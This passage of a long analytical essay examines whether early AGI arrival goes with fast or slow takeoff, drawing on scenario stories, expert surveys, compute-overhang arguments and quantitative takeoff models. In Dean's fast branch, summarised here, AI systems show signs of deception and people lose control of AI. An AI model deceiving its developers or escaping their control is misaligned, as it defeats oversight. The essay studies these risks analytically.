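The model is much less informative about whether arrival and takeoff go together, because respondents rated each condition separately and the researchers scored each pair by averaging the ratings. A fast takeoff gets a likelihood of 43.5 when paired with arrival in under 20 years and 44 when paired with arrival in over 40 years. These scores would be the same whether respondents thought the second pair was natural or absurd.

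A separate analysis found a strong negative correlation between a fast takeoff and arrival in over 40 years. This is based on people's opinions, since there is no record of takeoffs to study, and the time bands are very wide. Counting from 2022, the "under 20 years" band includes AGI in both 2028 and 2040. Kilian and colleagues describe timeline and transition as tightly interrelated, but they kept both, which morphological analysis allows.

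Romeo Dean, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, used a fork instead of a grid in *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, which follows a single history until coding is fully automated at AI companies and two histories afterwards. Dean wrote it over three Sundays and admits that it isn't very well researched. The summary puts the automation milestone in 2032, but its dated entry is January 2033.

In the first branch, the AI that automates coding chooses which research to pursue about as well as a typical researcher at its company. A month later, its successor matches the best researcher there. By April, AI has helped invent "brain-like" algorithms that need roughly a thousandth of the data. The company hesitates because its AI systems show signs of deception, and it spends some weeks working out how to train the next one to love humans. It starts the training run in July and has a superintelligence by the end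 of the summer, about eight months after the fork.

In the second branch, the breakthrough is AI that learns on the job. It improves only as fast as it gathers experience, and its research judgement is poor. At the end of 2033 it ranks around the 30th percentile of AI company researchers, and it doesn't reach the top of the human range until late 2034. Superintelligence follows in June 2035, 29 months after the fork. Dean's summary gives this branch about 18 months "by default", and most of the difference is probably due to the United States and China spending about a year sabotaging each other's projects. The branch is a good example of how people's actions after arrival can lengthen a takeoff.

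Dean advises other writers to estimate the two quantities separately, first settling on a year for full coding automation and only then asking how far away superintelligence is and how fast AI will get there. Writers who want two branches can set them at the 30th and 70th percentiles of their own takeoff estimates. Both branches will then seem fairly ordinary to the writer, who will also think there is a 60% chance that the real takeoff is faster than the fast branch or slower than the slow one. Stories chosen this way therefore don't test a plan against the extremes.

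The bigger difficulty with Dean's story is that its two branches differ in more than speed. In the fast branch, an American company leads and people lose control of AI, while in the slow branch, China leads and keeps control. Dean did this on purpose. The United States starts with more computing power, so a short race favors it but leaves less time to make AI safe. A longer race gives China time to use its factories and robots.

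These links are plausible, but a reader who compares the endings can't tell how much of the difference is due to speed, and a reader who rejects the links has no story to use. One commenter objected that cheap, very destructive weapons could cancel out even a huge industrial lead, so a slow takeoff might leave two rival powers and no winner. Separating speed from leadership would require at least one more branch, such as a slow takeoff with the United States ahead.

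### Who expects each combination

All four combinations have either a published scenario or a recognisable group of people who expect something like it.

| Combination | Scenario or view | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Early and fast | *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project | AI goes from research-engineer level to better than all humans at everything during 2027 |
| Early and slow | The "persistent bottleneck" view in Sarma and colleagues, with research automated by 2030 | A decade or more passes before superintelligence |
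| Late and fast | The fast branch of Dean's story | Coding is fully automatic in January 2033, and superintelligence exists by the end of that summer |
| Late and slow | The nearer group of "paradigm shift advocates" in Sarma and colleagues | AGI comes between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and AI then improves gradually |

*AI 2027* is the clearest case. It estimates that the crucial year of progress could plausibly go about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from roughly ten weeks to five years. Five years would put superintelligence at the end of 2031 and would probably make the takeoff slow. An early arrival with a slow takeoff is therefore within the margin of error of the best-known early and fast scenario.

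People who hold the persistent bottleneck view expect AI to run into limits after it has automated AI research. Further gains may get harder to find, or the work may have to wait for hardware, data or theoretical insights that AI can't easily produce faster. Critics reply that this view underestimates how much automated researchers would speed up the work and how well very capable systems could find ways around obstacles. The view is only about takeoff speed, so people who hold it belong in the early row only if they also expect automated AI research by 2030.

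A different group expects early AGI with gradual effects on the economy. Sarma and colleagues call them economic sceptics and cite the essay *AI as Normal Technology* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. On this view, regulation, the need to reorganise workplaces, shortages of robots and public opposition will slow AI's spread, and earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to overcome similar obstacles. By the definition used here, this is a claim about diffusion, although many people would call it a slow takeoff. A laboratory could have superintelligence within months while most of the economy carried on as before. Some people find that prospect especially worrying because outsiders would see so little of what was happening.

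This makes the economic sceptics hard to place. According to Sarma and colleagues, these sceptics may hold a range of views about when the technology arrives, but they expect economic transformation in the 2040s or later. They belong with the late and slow group if the milestone is transformative AI, but if it is AGI, their position doesn't determine which row they belong in.

A scenario with late arrival and fast takeoff has to explain why progress is slow before arrival and quick afterwards. Dean's explanation is that the two stages have different obstacles. During the 2020s and early 2030s, companies struggle to train AI on long, complicated coding tasks because good feedback on them is scarce and expensive. In early 2030, AI speeds up their research by only 40%. Once AI masters coding, that obstacle is gone, and AI gains research judgement with little extra effort. The leading company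 also increases the computing power it devotes to research fivefold. You can doubt any of these details and still accept that a shortage of training feedback could delay AGI by years without slowing the takeoff that follows.

For a late and slow future, Sarma and colleagues describe researchers who think that today's methods are a sound basis but need new designs added to them. They cite Yann LeCun as a detailed source for the broader view that larger models alone won't suffice. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer. Dean's slow branch also fits here, but only barely, because its takeoff lasts less than a year when counted from the full automation of AI research in late 2034 instead of from the automation of coding.

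Sarma and colleagues' table matching positions to timelines slightly weakens the case for two axes. The people who expect AGI earliest also expect a compressed takeoff, and those who expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s expect a gradual one. A more sceptical group, which puts AGI in the 2050s or later, considers the takeoff question premature. Nobody in the table expects a late arrival with a fast takeoff. Sarma and colleagues explicitly treat the two disputes as separate, but found that the typical positions fall along one line from early and fast to late and slow.

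That is some evidence that the other two combinations are less popular among experts. The positions are idealised types, though, and Sarma and colleagues say that individuals often hold mixtures of them. A scenario set also has a different purpose from an opinion survey. If a late and fast future can be coherently explained and would catch people unprepared, a lack of advocates isn't a good reason to leave it out.

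### How many stories this takes

Designers reasonably object that each additional two-way axis doubles the number of stories. Katzke thinks people can reason directly about combinations of four to six parameters at most. Beyond that, they need software or a shortcut.

One shortcut is to consider the variables one at a time. Katzke describes a study by Hua and Belfield of whether EU competition law would still work under different kinds of AI development. Four of its variables had three values and one had six, which makes 3^4 × 6 = 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield mostly tested the law against the 18 individual values instead. This method misses effects that depend on a combination. For example, Katzke notes that someone might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, and easy alignment to hard alignment, yet prefer AGI in five years if alignment is easy.

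Another shortcut is to add variables without adding stories. Suppose a designer has room for four stories, wants all four combinations of arrival and takeoff, and also cares whether the United States or China leads. A full set would need eight stories. Four can still include every pair of values once:

| Story | Arrival | Takeoff | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early | Fast | United States |
| 2 | Early | Slow | China |
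| 3 | Late | Fast | China |
| 4 | Late | Slow | United States |

Each country leads in one early and one late future, and in one fast and one slow takeoff. With eight stories, the same method works for up to seven two-way variables. But this set leaves out half of the possible combinations, including an early, fast takeoff led by China, which some governments would want to plan for. Any two of these stories also differ in two respects, so a reader who compares only two has the same trouble as with Dean's branches.

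Designers can also write less by having scenarios share an opening. The Centre for Future Generations did this for some of its scenarios and had them diverge at a distinctive event, much as Dean did. Four combinations of arrival time and takeoff speed then need only two openings, one for early arrival and one for late, with two endings each. Özcan and colleagues' set already has five stories with two endings each, so splitting some of them by takeoff speed wouldn't have made the set longer. It would, however, have replaced some of the endings they chose, which depend on matters such as whether an arms race leads to war.

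The Centre's team also merged a variation into another story if changing one parameter within a group of similar scenarios made no real difference to the decisions a reader would face. By that rule, a department whose commitments all end by 2030 could merge the two late combinations and keep three stories, while a pension fund with obligations into the 2050s would need all four.

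## The claim that earlier arrival brings a slower takeoff

A single pace variable ties early arrival to a fast takeoff. Some people instead expect that the earlier AGI arrives, the longer it will take to become superintelligence. If they are right, "early and slow" and "late and fast" are the more likely combinations. Their two arguments concern the computing power available when AGI arrives and how useful AI becomes before then.

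### Hardware that waits for an idea

The hardware argument goes back at least to Shulman and Sandberg's conference paper *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), which considers what happens if computers become powerful enough for human-level AI before anyone knows how to program it. Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) explains that the first human-level AI needs both enough hardware and the right software, and that a lot depends on which comes last.

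If hardware is the last requirement to be met, researchers build the AI as soon as they can afford a big enough computer. The AI needs all of that computer's capacity, so they can't run many copies, and further progress has to wait for more hardware. If software is the last requirement, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing idea. Once they find it, they can immediately run many copies of the AI, or faster and larger versions. Computing power that already exists but isn't yet used for the most capable AI is called a compute overhang.

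Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that when hardware first allows human-level AI, a project can afford to run 100 copies of an AI researcher, and that the same money buys twice as much hardware every two years. If the idea arrives ten years late, the project can run 3,200 copies. Suppose that getting from AGI to superintelligence takes 1,000 researcher-years and that the copies can divide the work perfectly. The 100 copies would need ten years, or a little over four if their number doubles every two years, while the 3,200 copies would need less than four months.

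Perfect division of labour is a generous assumption, and it is hard to reconcile with Sandberg's own reasons for thinking that software might come last. He noted that a billionfold increase in hardware since 1970, with 20 times as many people in computer science, had not made AI radically more intelligent. His explanation was that some research has to happen in sequence, so 10,000 people working for a year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten. The same limit would apply to AI researchers. If 32 times as many copies do only about 5.7 times as much research (the square root of 32), the late takeoff lasts 21 months and counts as slow here. Spare hardware could still help by making each copy think faster or by speeding up experiments that run on computers.

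Sandberg also concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth takeoff. That follows only if sufficient hardware arrives roughly when expected, and Sandberg thought cheap human-level processors were plausible by about 2040. If AGI needs far more hardware than that, it could be late because the hardware is late. There would then be little hardware overhang, and a late, slow takeoff would be coherent.

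### From a prediction to a strategy

In a footnote to *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination of arrival time and takeoff speed was early arrival with a slow takeoff. Early arrival seemed to them "more amenable to coordination" and more likely to bring a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". A slow takeoff would give people more time to learn from experiments how to make AI safe.

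Shulman and Sandberg treated the arrival date as depending mostly on how hard the software was to write. A company that builds AI partly chooses that date, so the footnote can also give it a reason to hurry.

The fullest version of the case comes from Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. Neither worked at OpenAI or fully accepted the conclusion, but they tried to state the argument as well as they could:

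1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast one. Governments have time to respond, and developers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.
2. A slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early, because there is less spare computing power now and fewer companies would have to agree to slow down.
3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. Researchers can run safety experiments on very powerful systems, and lawmakers, who tend to react to events, have something to react to.
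4. People can get through an early, slow takeoff safely. This was the step they understood least, since it depends on how hard it is to align AI.

Hadshar and Lintz accept that late arrival with an equally slow takeoff would be even better, because people would have as much time during takeoff and more before it. The case for hurrying therefore depends on the second premise, that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. They counted only a handful of leading developers to coordinate in 2023, all Western and most openly concerned about risk. They thought the hardware overhang could jump if chip technology improved suddenly, if much more money became available, or if a ban on large training runs left chips accumulating.

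The third premise is about how the time a pause adds before takeoff compares in value with the time it removes from takeoff. Nobody has measured how much time would be removed or how much more valuable it would be. One reader guessed that a six-month pause would shorten takeoff by three months, because chips would keep improving during the pause. Another thought a month during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as a month before it. Together, these guesses make the pause a bad deal, because it gains six months before takeoff and loses the equivalent of 30. But if the pause shortened takeoff by only two weeks, the loss would be equivalent to about five months before takeoff, and the pause would come out slightly ahead.

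A more basic objection in the same discussion was that companies can clearly bring arrival forward but can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. One participant conceded that the important actors probably have more direct control over arrival time than over takeoff speed. If so, a company might hurry and lose a year of preparation without gaining any takeoff time.

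The reader who made this objection still favoured hurrying, using invented odds of survival. If the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, hurrying lowers the odds from 1% to zero. If overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, hurrying raises them from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the odds are 25% with hurrying and 3% without. On these figures, hurrying is better unless the first world is more than about 98% likely. But the reader assumed the tenfold benefit in the second world, which critics of the overhang argument dispute.

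### AI that helps before AGI

The second argument, from the LessWrong post *For every choice of AGI difficulty*, builds on Christiano's point that weaker AI systems can speed up research before AGI arrives. They also earn money that pays for more research, and they free people to work on AI. The post treats the research needed for AGI as a fixed amount, equal to the speed of research multiplied by time.

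Suppose AGI needs 20 years of research at today's speed. If AI doesn't speed up research until AGI exists, AGI arrives after 20 years. If AI becomes useful gradually, research might run at today's speed for eight years, twice that speed for four, and four times that speed for one. That also adds up to 20 years of research (8 + 8 + 4), but AGI arrives after 13.

In the overhang argument, an early arrival causes a slower takeoff, whereas under gradualism a gradual rise in AI's usefulness causes AGI to arrive earlier. Gradualism is therefore not a reason to hurry, because bringing AGI forward by some other means wouldn't make the systems before it more useful.

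The speed-up in the example is also over by the time takeoff begins, because takeoff in this grid starts at AGI. The step from AGI to superintelligence could take ten weeks or ten years on either path.

The argument also holds the difficulty of AGI fixed. The post's title originally left this condition out, and the writer added it after a reader complained. The writer accepts that someone can coherently expect a late, gradual takeoff if every improvement in AI is hard, or an early, sudden one if explosive growth needs only modest abilities. The condition matters a lot to a planner who doesn't know how hard AGI is, because greater difficulty could both delay arrival and lengthen the takeoff, which is the link a single pace variable assumes.

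Even with difficulty fixed, the result depends on what else the two paths have in common. Another reader showed this with two toy cases, which use an intermediate AI half as difficult to build as AGI. The reader called the common date Y. With Y set at 20 years, they come out as follows:

| What the paths share at first | AGI on the sudden path | AGI on the gradual path, before any speed-up | AGI on the gradual path, after the speed-up |
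|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives in year 20 | Year 20 | Year 20 | Year 10 |
| The intermediate AI arrives in year 20 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 25 |

In the first case, useful early systems bring AGI forward by ten years, so the gradual path reaches AGI first. In the second, the sudden path jumps straight from the intermediate AI to AGI, while the gradual path needs another ten years. Early systems speed up the gradual path here too, but the sudden path still gets there first.

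The second result is a little fragile because the reader moved the intermediate AI ten years earlier, from year 20 to year 10, but moved AGI only five years earlier. If AGI had also moved by ten years, the two paths would have tied. Still, the example shows that holding the difficulty of AGI fixed doesn't settle which path is quicker. The second case is arguably closer to a planner's position, because a planner can see what AI does today and wants to know how long the rest will take.

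Another objection is that if developers on the sudden path already spend as much as they usefully can, the extra investment that useful AI attracts on the gradual path won't bring AGI any sooner.

### Early arrival has overhangs of its own

People who discussed Altman's footnote disagreed about what "compute overhang" meant. Some took it to mean the gap between the hardware the first AGI uses and the hardware a more efficient design would need. That gap is probably smaller if AGI comes early, when chips are more expensive and algorithms are less efficient.

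Others meant the room developers have to scale up, and very early arrival leaves plenty of it. If the first AGI uses 1% of the world's suitable chips, its developer could in principle scale up a hundredfold by buying or renting the rest, without waiting for new factories. If a later AGI already uses a quarter of the chips, its developer could scale up only fourfold.

In February 2024, critics also objected that Altman's reported ambition to raise as much as $7 trillion for chip production would increase the overhang he had warned about. One commenter roughly estimated that if one AGI needs 20 chips at $25,000 each, or $500,000 in total, then $900 billion of AI chips a year is enough for 1.8 million AGIs. Doubling chip production would double that number. Extra chips might also make AGI arrive sooner, with more hardware available, and then the footnote's reasoning would fail.

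Defenders replied that new chips would go straight into AI data centres, so developers would learn as they scaled up and no idle stock would accumulate. This reply is reasonable if developers use every chip for their best systems, but weaker if the new factories also make chips for other purposes that someone could later switch to AI.

The overhang could also shrink if countries slowed chip production instead of AI research. A reader of Hadshar and Lintz thought this would be easier to coordinate, because chipmaking depends on a fragile supply chain spread across several countries. In 2010, Sandberg had considered slowing hardware progress but wondered who would want to.

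A fast takeoff may not need spare chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a "software intelligence explosion" in which AI that can do AI research finds better algorithms and training methods for existing hardware. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. An early arrival could quite easily lead to a fast takeoff if superintelligence is three years of ordinary progress beyond fully automated research, but software alone probably wouldn't be enough if it is ten years beyond.

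### A model of pausing

The footnote's logic suggests that a pause in AI research could backfire, because chips would keep accumulating. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post from 2023, explores this with a simple formula:

capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

Spending, hardware and software each have limited room to grow, and takeoff starts when total capability reaches a fixed threshold. If developers reach it by spending ten times as much, they need only a tenth as much improvement from hardware and software combined. The remaining improvements are still available when takeoff starts, and AI researchers can then make them quickly.

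Spending also affects how many AIs can do research. A bigger training run needs a bigger supercomputer, which can run more copies of the trained AI. In the model, 100 times the investment allows ten times as many copies, which do about 3.2 times as much research.

The writer then supposed that developers use up the pool of possible investment three times as fast before takeoff, which raises the maximum speed of takeoff from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Without the effect of extra copies, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. The absolute numbers are unrealistically high. The writer set several parameters arbitrarily and meant the numbers only to show directions and relative sizes. They are also peak speeds, so they don't show how long a takeoff lasts.

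The result changes if investment would have reached its maximum before takeoff anyway, which is more likely if AGI arrives late. In that case, spending more at the start does not change takeoff speed, though it gives people more time to study capable models.

Pausing software research speeds up the takeoff in the model, much as extra investment does, because more software improvements are left for AI to find. This supports the warning about pauses, but it also means that spending more to arrive sooner speeds up the takeoff instead of slowing it. Hurrying slows the takeoff only if most of the extra progress comes from software and doesn't increase the number of copies that developers can run.

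One reader replied that the model underestimates the benefits of spending quickly. The reader argued that the room to increase spending doubles every couple of years as chip production grows, so using it up sooner gives it less time to grow. Another pointed out that technical limits set the actual takeoff speed only if nobody is in control. Developers who coordinated well could go far more slowly than the technology allows, and a pause might help them coordinate that well.

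Whether a delay shortens the takeoff depends on its cause. In a thought experiment from the debate over Altman's chip plans, everyone on Earth hibernates for 20 years and then carries on. AGI arrives 20 years later, but no extra chips exist, so the takeoff is just as long as before. Other delays work differently:

| Cause of the delay | Spare capacity when AGI arrives | Likely effect on takeoff |
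|---|---|---|
| Everything stops, including chip factories | Unchanged | None |
| AI research stops but chip production continues | More and cheaper chips | Shorter |
| Researchers take longer to find a missing idea | More and cheaper chips | Shorter |
| AGI needs more hardware than people expected | Few spare chips | Longer |
| Developers spend less on training runs | More room to raise spending, fewer software improvements left | Disputed |

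The designer of a late scenario needs to decide why AGI was late before choosing how fast the takeoff should be.

### The case for late and fast

Some people have used Altman's grid to reach the opposite preference. One forum commenter tentatively chose late arrival with a fast takeoff because the biggest dangers seemed to be an unsolved alignment problem and competitive pressure to release unsafe AI. Late arrival gives researchers longer to solve the problem, and a fast takeoff gives rivals less time to race. The commenter agreed that early arrival tends to make takeoff slower, but didn't think a slow takeoff was a good enough reason to want early arrival.

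A reply argued that a slow takeoff would also produce warning signs, which could persuade governments and companies to act. The commenter accepted this but doubted that better governance would outweigh the extra years of competition. The reply also noted that some of the effects depend on the dates. Early arrival might stop China from catching up if AI would otherwise arrive in 30 years, but it makes much less difference if AI would otherwise arrive in ten.

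Another commenter thought the overhang was already dangerously large, so early arrival would gain little, while waiting would give time to train a new generation of researchers and perhaps to enhance human intelligence. A fast takeoff would then probably leave one AI in charge, which this commenter preferred to many competing AIs that might threaten one another with catastrophe. That preference is a huge gamble on the one AI being safe, and a single AI in charge is what many people who worry about fast takeoffs fear.

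### OpenAI's position since 2023

Altman, a leading proponent of the view that early arrival favours a slow takeoff, came to take a fast takeoff more seriously while also thinking that superintelligence was near. In a Reddit question session in early 2025, covered in Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s Reddit AMA*, he said that a fast takeoff seemed more plausible to him than it had a couple of years earlier. Later that year, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that superintelligence was close and that "the takeoff has started", though he was evidently counting from a starting point before AGI.

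The company has also talked more about slowing down on purpose. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI asked whether the whole field should slow development as it approaches AI capable of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, wrote that by September 2026 the company reported its AI agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers did, while its chief scientist hoped for a slowdown. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote for OpenAI that fully autonomous self-improvement was not yet happening and that nobody should pursue it until it was safe. Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* still listed an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, with people remaining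 in the loop.

In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve over time, and the education technology writer Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, complained that they therefore amounted to no limits at all. On a podcast a week later, Sam Altman said he was not highly confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and that there would have to be limits on "how fast and how far" it could go (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' is near*).

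None of this contradicts the 2023 footnote, since early arrival could reduce the overhang and still leave a takeoff too fast to manage. But with such limits, people would be slowing the takeoff deliberately, whether AGI came early or late.

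## The claim that earlier arrival goes with a faster takeoff

Many forecasters expect early arrival to come with a fast takeoff, as a single pace variable would imply. They usually argue that the two share causes. If AGI needs little computing power, developers can reach it soon, and the steps around it are probably small as well. If AI is good at speeding up AI research, it brings AGI forward and then shortens the time from AGI to superintelligence.

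This example uses invented figures to show how AI's help with research affects both arrival time and takeoff speed. Suppose that people working without AI would need ten more years to reach AGI and another five to reach superintelligence. If AI helps a lot, research might run at 2 times its unaided speed before AGI and 10 times its unaided speed afterwards. AGI then arrives in five years and takeoff lasts six months. If AI helps only a little, and the multiples are 1.25 and 2, AGI arrives in eight years and takeoff lasts two and a half years.

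The overhang argument mostly concerns what happens if people delay AGI while chips accumulate, whereas the common-cause argument concerns what we could infer about the technology from a late arrival. Someone can therefore consistently believe that a deliberate pause would shorten the takeoff and also that, if AGI comes late without any pause, AI research has probably turned out to be hard and takeoff will be long. The two arguments conflict mainly over delays that nobody chose, such as a long search for a missing idea.

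### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy was an early attempt to quantify how arrival time relates to takeoff speed. Its arrival dates, with a median of 2043 for AGI, are now outdated because computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson assumed. The way the model connects arrival with takeoff is still useful, and it depends on two quantities.

The AGI training requirement is the number of arithmetic operations it would take to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. Davidson's median was 10^36, when the largest training run so far had used about 3 × 10^24. Better algorithms make each operation count for more, so the model tracks effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms:

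effective compute of the largest training run = quality of algorithms × operations per dollar × dollars spent

The other quantity is the gap between AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can perform all of them. Davidson measures it by how many times more effective compute the second AI needs. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude, though anything from one to eight orders seemed plausible. The length of takeoff is roughly the size of the gap divided by the speed at which developers cross it.

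With human investment alone, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year in a simple version of the model, so a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to close. The full model adds bottlenecks, which lengthen this to about 12 years, and then has AI take over part of the research, which cuts the time to about five years. Davidson also ran the model thousands of times with randomly drawn parameter values, and the median takeoff was about three years.

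Part of that last drop comes from the link between arrival and takeoff. A low training requirement can't go with a large gap, because the gap has to fit between today's AI and AGI. A requirement of 10^36 is about 11.5 orders of magnitude above a run of 3 × 10^24, but a requirement of 10^31 is only 6.5 above it. Some of that distance lies before the 20% milestone, since the AI of 2023 was far from performing a fifth of cognitive tasks. If reaching the milestone takes three orders of magnitude, a requirement of 10^31 leaves at most 3.5 for the gap, which is less than Davidson's best guess. Excluding such impossible pairs lowered the median gap in the random runs to about 3.3.

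A low training requirement for AGI also lets developers cross the gap faster. Developers can quickly enlarge a training run by using a bigger share of the world's AI chips, and if AGI is easy to train, that share will still be small when takeoff begins. In the simple version, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share can still rise and by about 0.4 once it can't. Crossing a gap of two orders of magnitude at the faster rate takes just under three years, while crossing a gap of four at the slower rate takes ten.

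In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gave personal odds for both requirements. The odds measure takeoff from the point where AI can do 20% of tasks to the point where it can do 100%, and they are conditional on AGI arriving by 2100.

| Length of takeoff | Median requirement of 10^36 | Median requirement of 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | About 25% | About 40% |
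| Under 3 years | About 50% | About 70% |
| Under 10 years | About 80% | About 90% |

The 15% given earlier for a takeoff of under a year assumed continuous progress, while these odds allow for sudden jumps. Davidson called the probabilities "not robust", so the difference between the columns matters more than any single number. The difference is real, but even with the lower requirement, takeoff has a three-in-ten chance of lasting three years or more. Readers can try other values in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which also includes a set of 10,000 runs with lower requirements.

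The odds are less informative about takeoff in the grid's sense, which starts at AGI. Davidson's best guess of under a year for that stage rests mainly on how many copies of the AI could work on research. Astral Codex Ten repeats a sample calculation in which developers train AGI with 10^32 operations over four months, then use a tenth of the same computing power to run copies. If each copy needs 10^16 operations a second, they can run 100 million copies. If training AGI took only 10^31 operations, the same calculation would give 10 million.

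If AGI is easier to build, its takeoff could start with fewer AI researchers, which by itself would make the takeoff longer. An AI that is cheaper to train is probably also cheaper to run, which would offset part of this. More of the easy improvements would also remain when takeoff starts. Still, Davidson's two reasons for the link, a smaller gap and more room to spend, are mostly about the years before AGI, so they are weaker evidence about the years after it.

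### A wider gap reverses the link

In Davidson's model, earlier arrival can also go with a slower takeoff. If the training requirement stays at 10^36 and the gap widens from four orders of magnitude to six, AI that can perform 20% of tasks needs 10^30 operations instead of 10^32. That AI comes earlier and, as in the gradualist argument from the previous section, makes AGI arrive earlier too. But takeoff, counted from the 20% milestone, takes longer.

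Davidson found that shortening the takeoff by two years in this way delays AGI by about three years. If AGI would arrive in 2040 after a five-year takeoff, narrowing the gap enough to produce a three-year takeoff would delay it to about 2043. The 20% milestone would move from 2035 to about 2040.

A reviewer of Davidson's report, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, found it counter-intuitive that a smaller gap should mean later AGI and asked for a warning wherever the effect came up. The reviewer also asked how strongly each parameter correlated with arrival time and takeoff speed across all the random runs. Davidson's sensitivity analysis varied one parameter at a time and held the rest at their defaults, which can mislead if a parameter matters much more when the others are high or low.

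Whether early arrival goes with a fast takeoff therefore depends on what the forecaster is unsure about. In the invented example below, the training requirement is either low or high and the gap is either narrow or wide, with all four combinations equally likely. AGI arrives six years earlier with a wide gap than with a narrow one, and takeoff lasts four years longer, matching Davidson's three-to-two ratio. In the middle column, the forecaster is very unsure of the requirement, so a high requirement delays AGI by 16 years and lengthens takeoff by four compared with a low one. In the right-hand column, the forecaster nearly knows the requirement, so a high one delays AGI by only four years and lengthens takeoff by one.

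| Case | Requirement very uncertain | Requirement nearly known |
|---|---|---|
| Low requirement, wide gap | AGI in 2029, takeoff of 6 years | AGI in 2035, takeoff of 7.5 years |
| Low requirement, narrow gap | AGI in 2035, takeoff of 2 years | AGI in 2041, takeoff of 3.5 years |
| High requirement, wide gap | AGI in 2045, takeoff of 10 years | AGI in 2039, takeoff of 8.5 years |
| High requirement, narrow gap | AGI in 2051, takeoff of 6 years | AGI in 2045, takeoff of 4.5 years |

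In the middle column, the two earliest arrivals have an average takeoff of four years and the two latest an average of eight. In the right-hand column, these averages are reversed. Both columns use the same mechanism and differ only in what the forecaster knows. In 2023 the training requirement was uncertain by many orders of magnitude, so it was reasonable to expect earlier arrival to go with a faster takeoff. As evidence about the requirement improves, this link should weaken and could even reverse.

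In the reviewer's own forecast, earlier arrival goes with a faster takeoff for another reason, which is that both depend on whether some new algorithmic trick exists. The reviewer saw a good chance that such a trick, of a kind the model can't represent, would bring AGI much sooner and make the takeoff much faster. Without one, the reviewer thought takeoff could be slower than Davidson predicted, because the gap might be wider than the evidence suggested.

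### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts later than Davidson's model and continues past AGI, so it is more relevant here. It covers three stages.

1. The model first estimates when AI will automate coding. It extends METR's measurements of time horizons, the length of coding task (in human working time) that AI can complete at a given success rate. METR is a research organisation that tests AI systems. The stage ends with the Automated Coder, and the model adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power, for AI's help with research and for the possibility that horizons grow faster than exponentially.
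2. AI then acquires research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can do all AI research without people. It goes faster if the Automated Coder already has good taste, or if its taste improves quickly.
3. After that, AI improves itself. Some runs of the model reach superintelligence within months. In others the self-improvement fizzles out, and superintelligence has to wait for more computing power.

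The last stage depends heavily on *b*, which is the time AI takes to double the speed of AI research divided by the time the previous doubling took. If *b* is below 1, each doubling is quicker than the last and progress speeds up faster and faster until it meets some limit, while above 1 each doubling is slower. For simplicity, the project calculates *b* as if only research taste were improving, with no extra chips and no better coding.

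The formula compares how quickly new ideas get harder to find (*h*) with how quickly research taste improves (*t*):

*b* = 2^(*h*/*t* − 1)

In the median case *h* is 0.315 and *t* is 0.248, which gives a *b* of about 1.2. Each doubling then takes about 2.4 times as much research as the one before. AI does that research twice as fast, so the doubling takes 1.2 times as long. Small differences in *b* add up quickly, as they do here if the first doubling takes six months (an invented figure):

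| *b* | Length of the fifth doubling | Time until research is 32 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | About 6 weeks | About 17 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | About 12 months | About 45 months |

Takeoffs in the model are actually quicker than these, because the supply of chips grows and coding still improves a little. With the parameter values of Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the project, superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within one year in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%. Lifland's own estimates are 30% and 60%. He raised the second figure so much mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

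### How strong the link is in the model

The forecasters' earlier model, published with *AI 2027*, had a *b* of about 0.7. In the newer model, again with Lifland's parameters, *b* is below 0.7 in 17% of all runs and in 35% of the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. (A superhuman coder is a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder.) Such a steep takeoff is therefore about twice as likely in the very early runs as in all runs, though about two-thirds of the very early runs don't have one.

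The AI Futures Project gives two reasons for the link. The first is the common-cause argument that some parameters make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder, which follows from using the same equations throughout. The second is the forecasters' assumption that AI tends to acquire research taste quickly in runs where it learns coding quickly. This is sensible, since better training methods could easily help with both, but the 35% can't be evidence for an assumption they put into the model. The figure also doesn't show how much of the link each reason accounts for.

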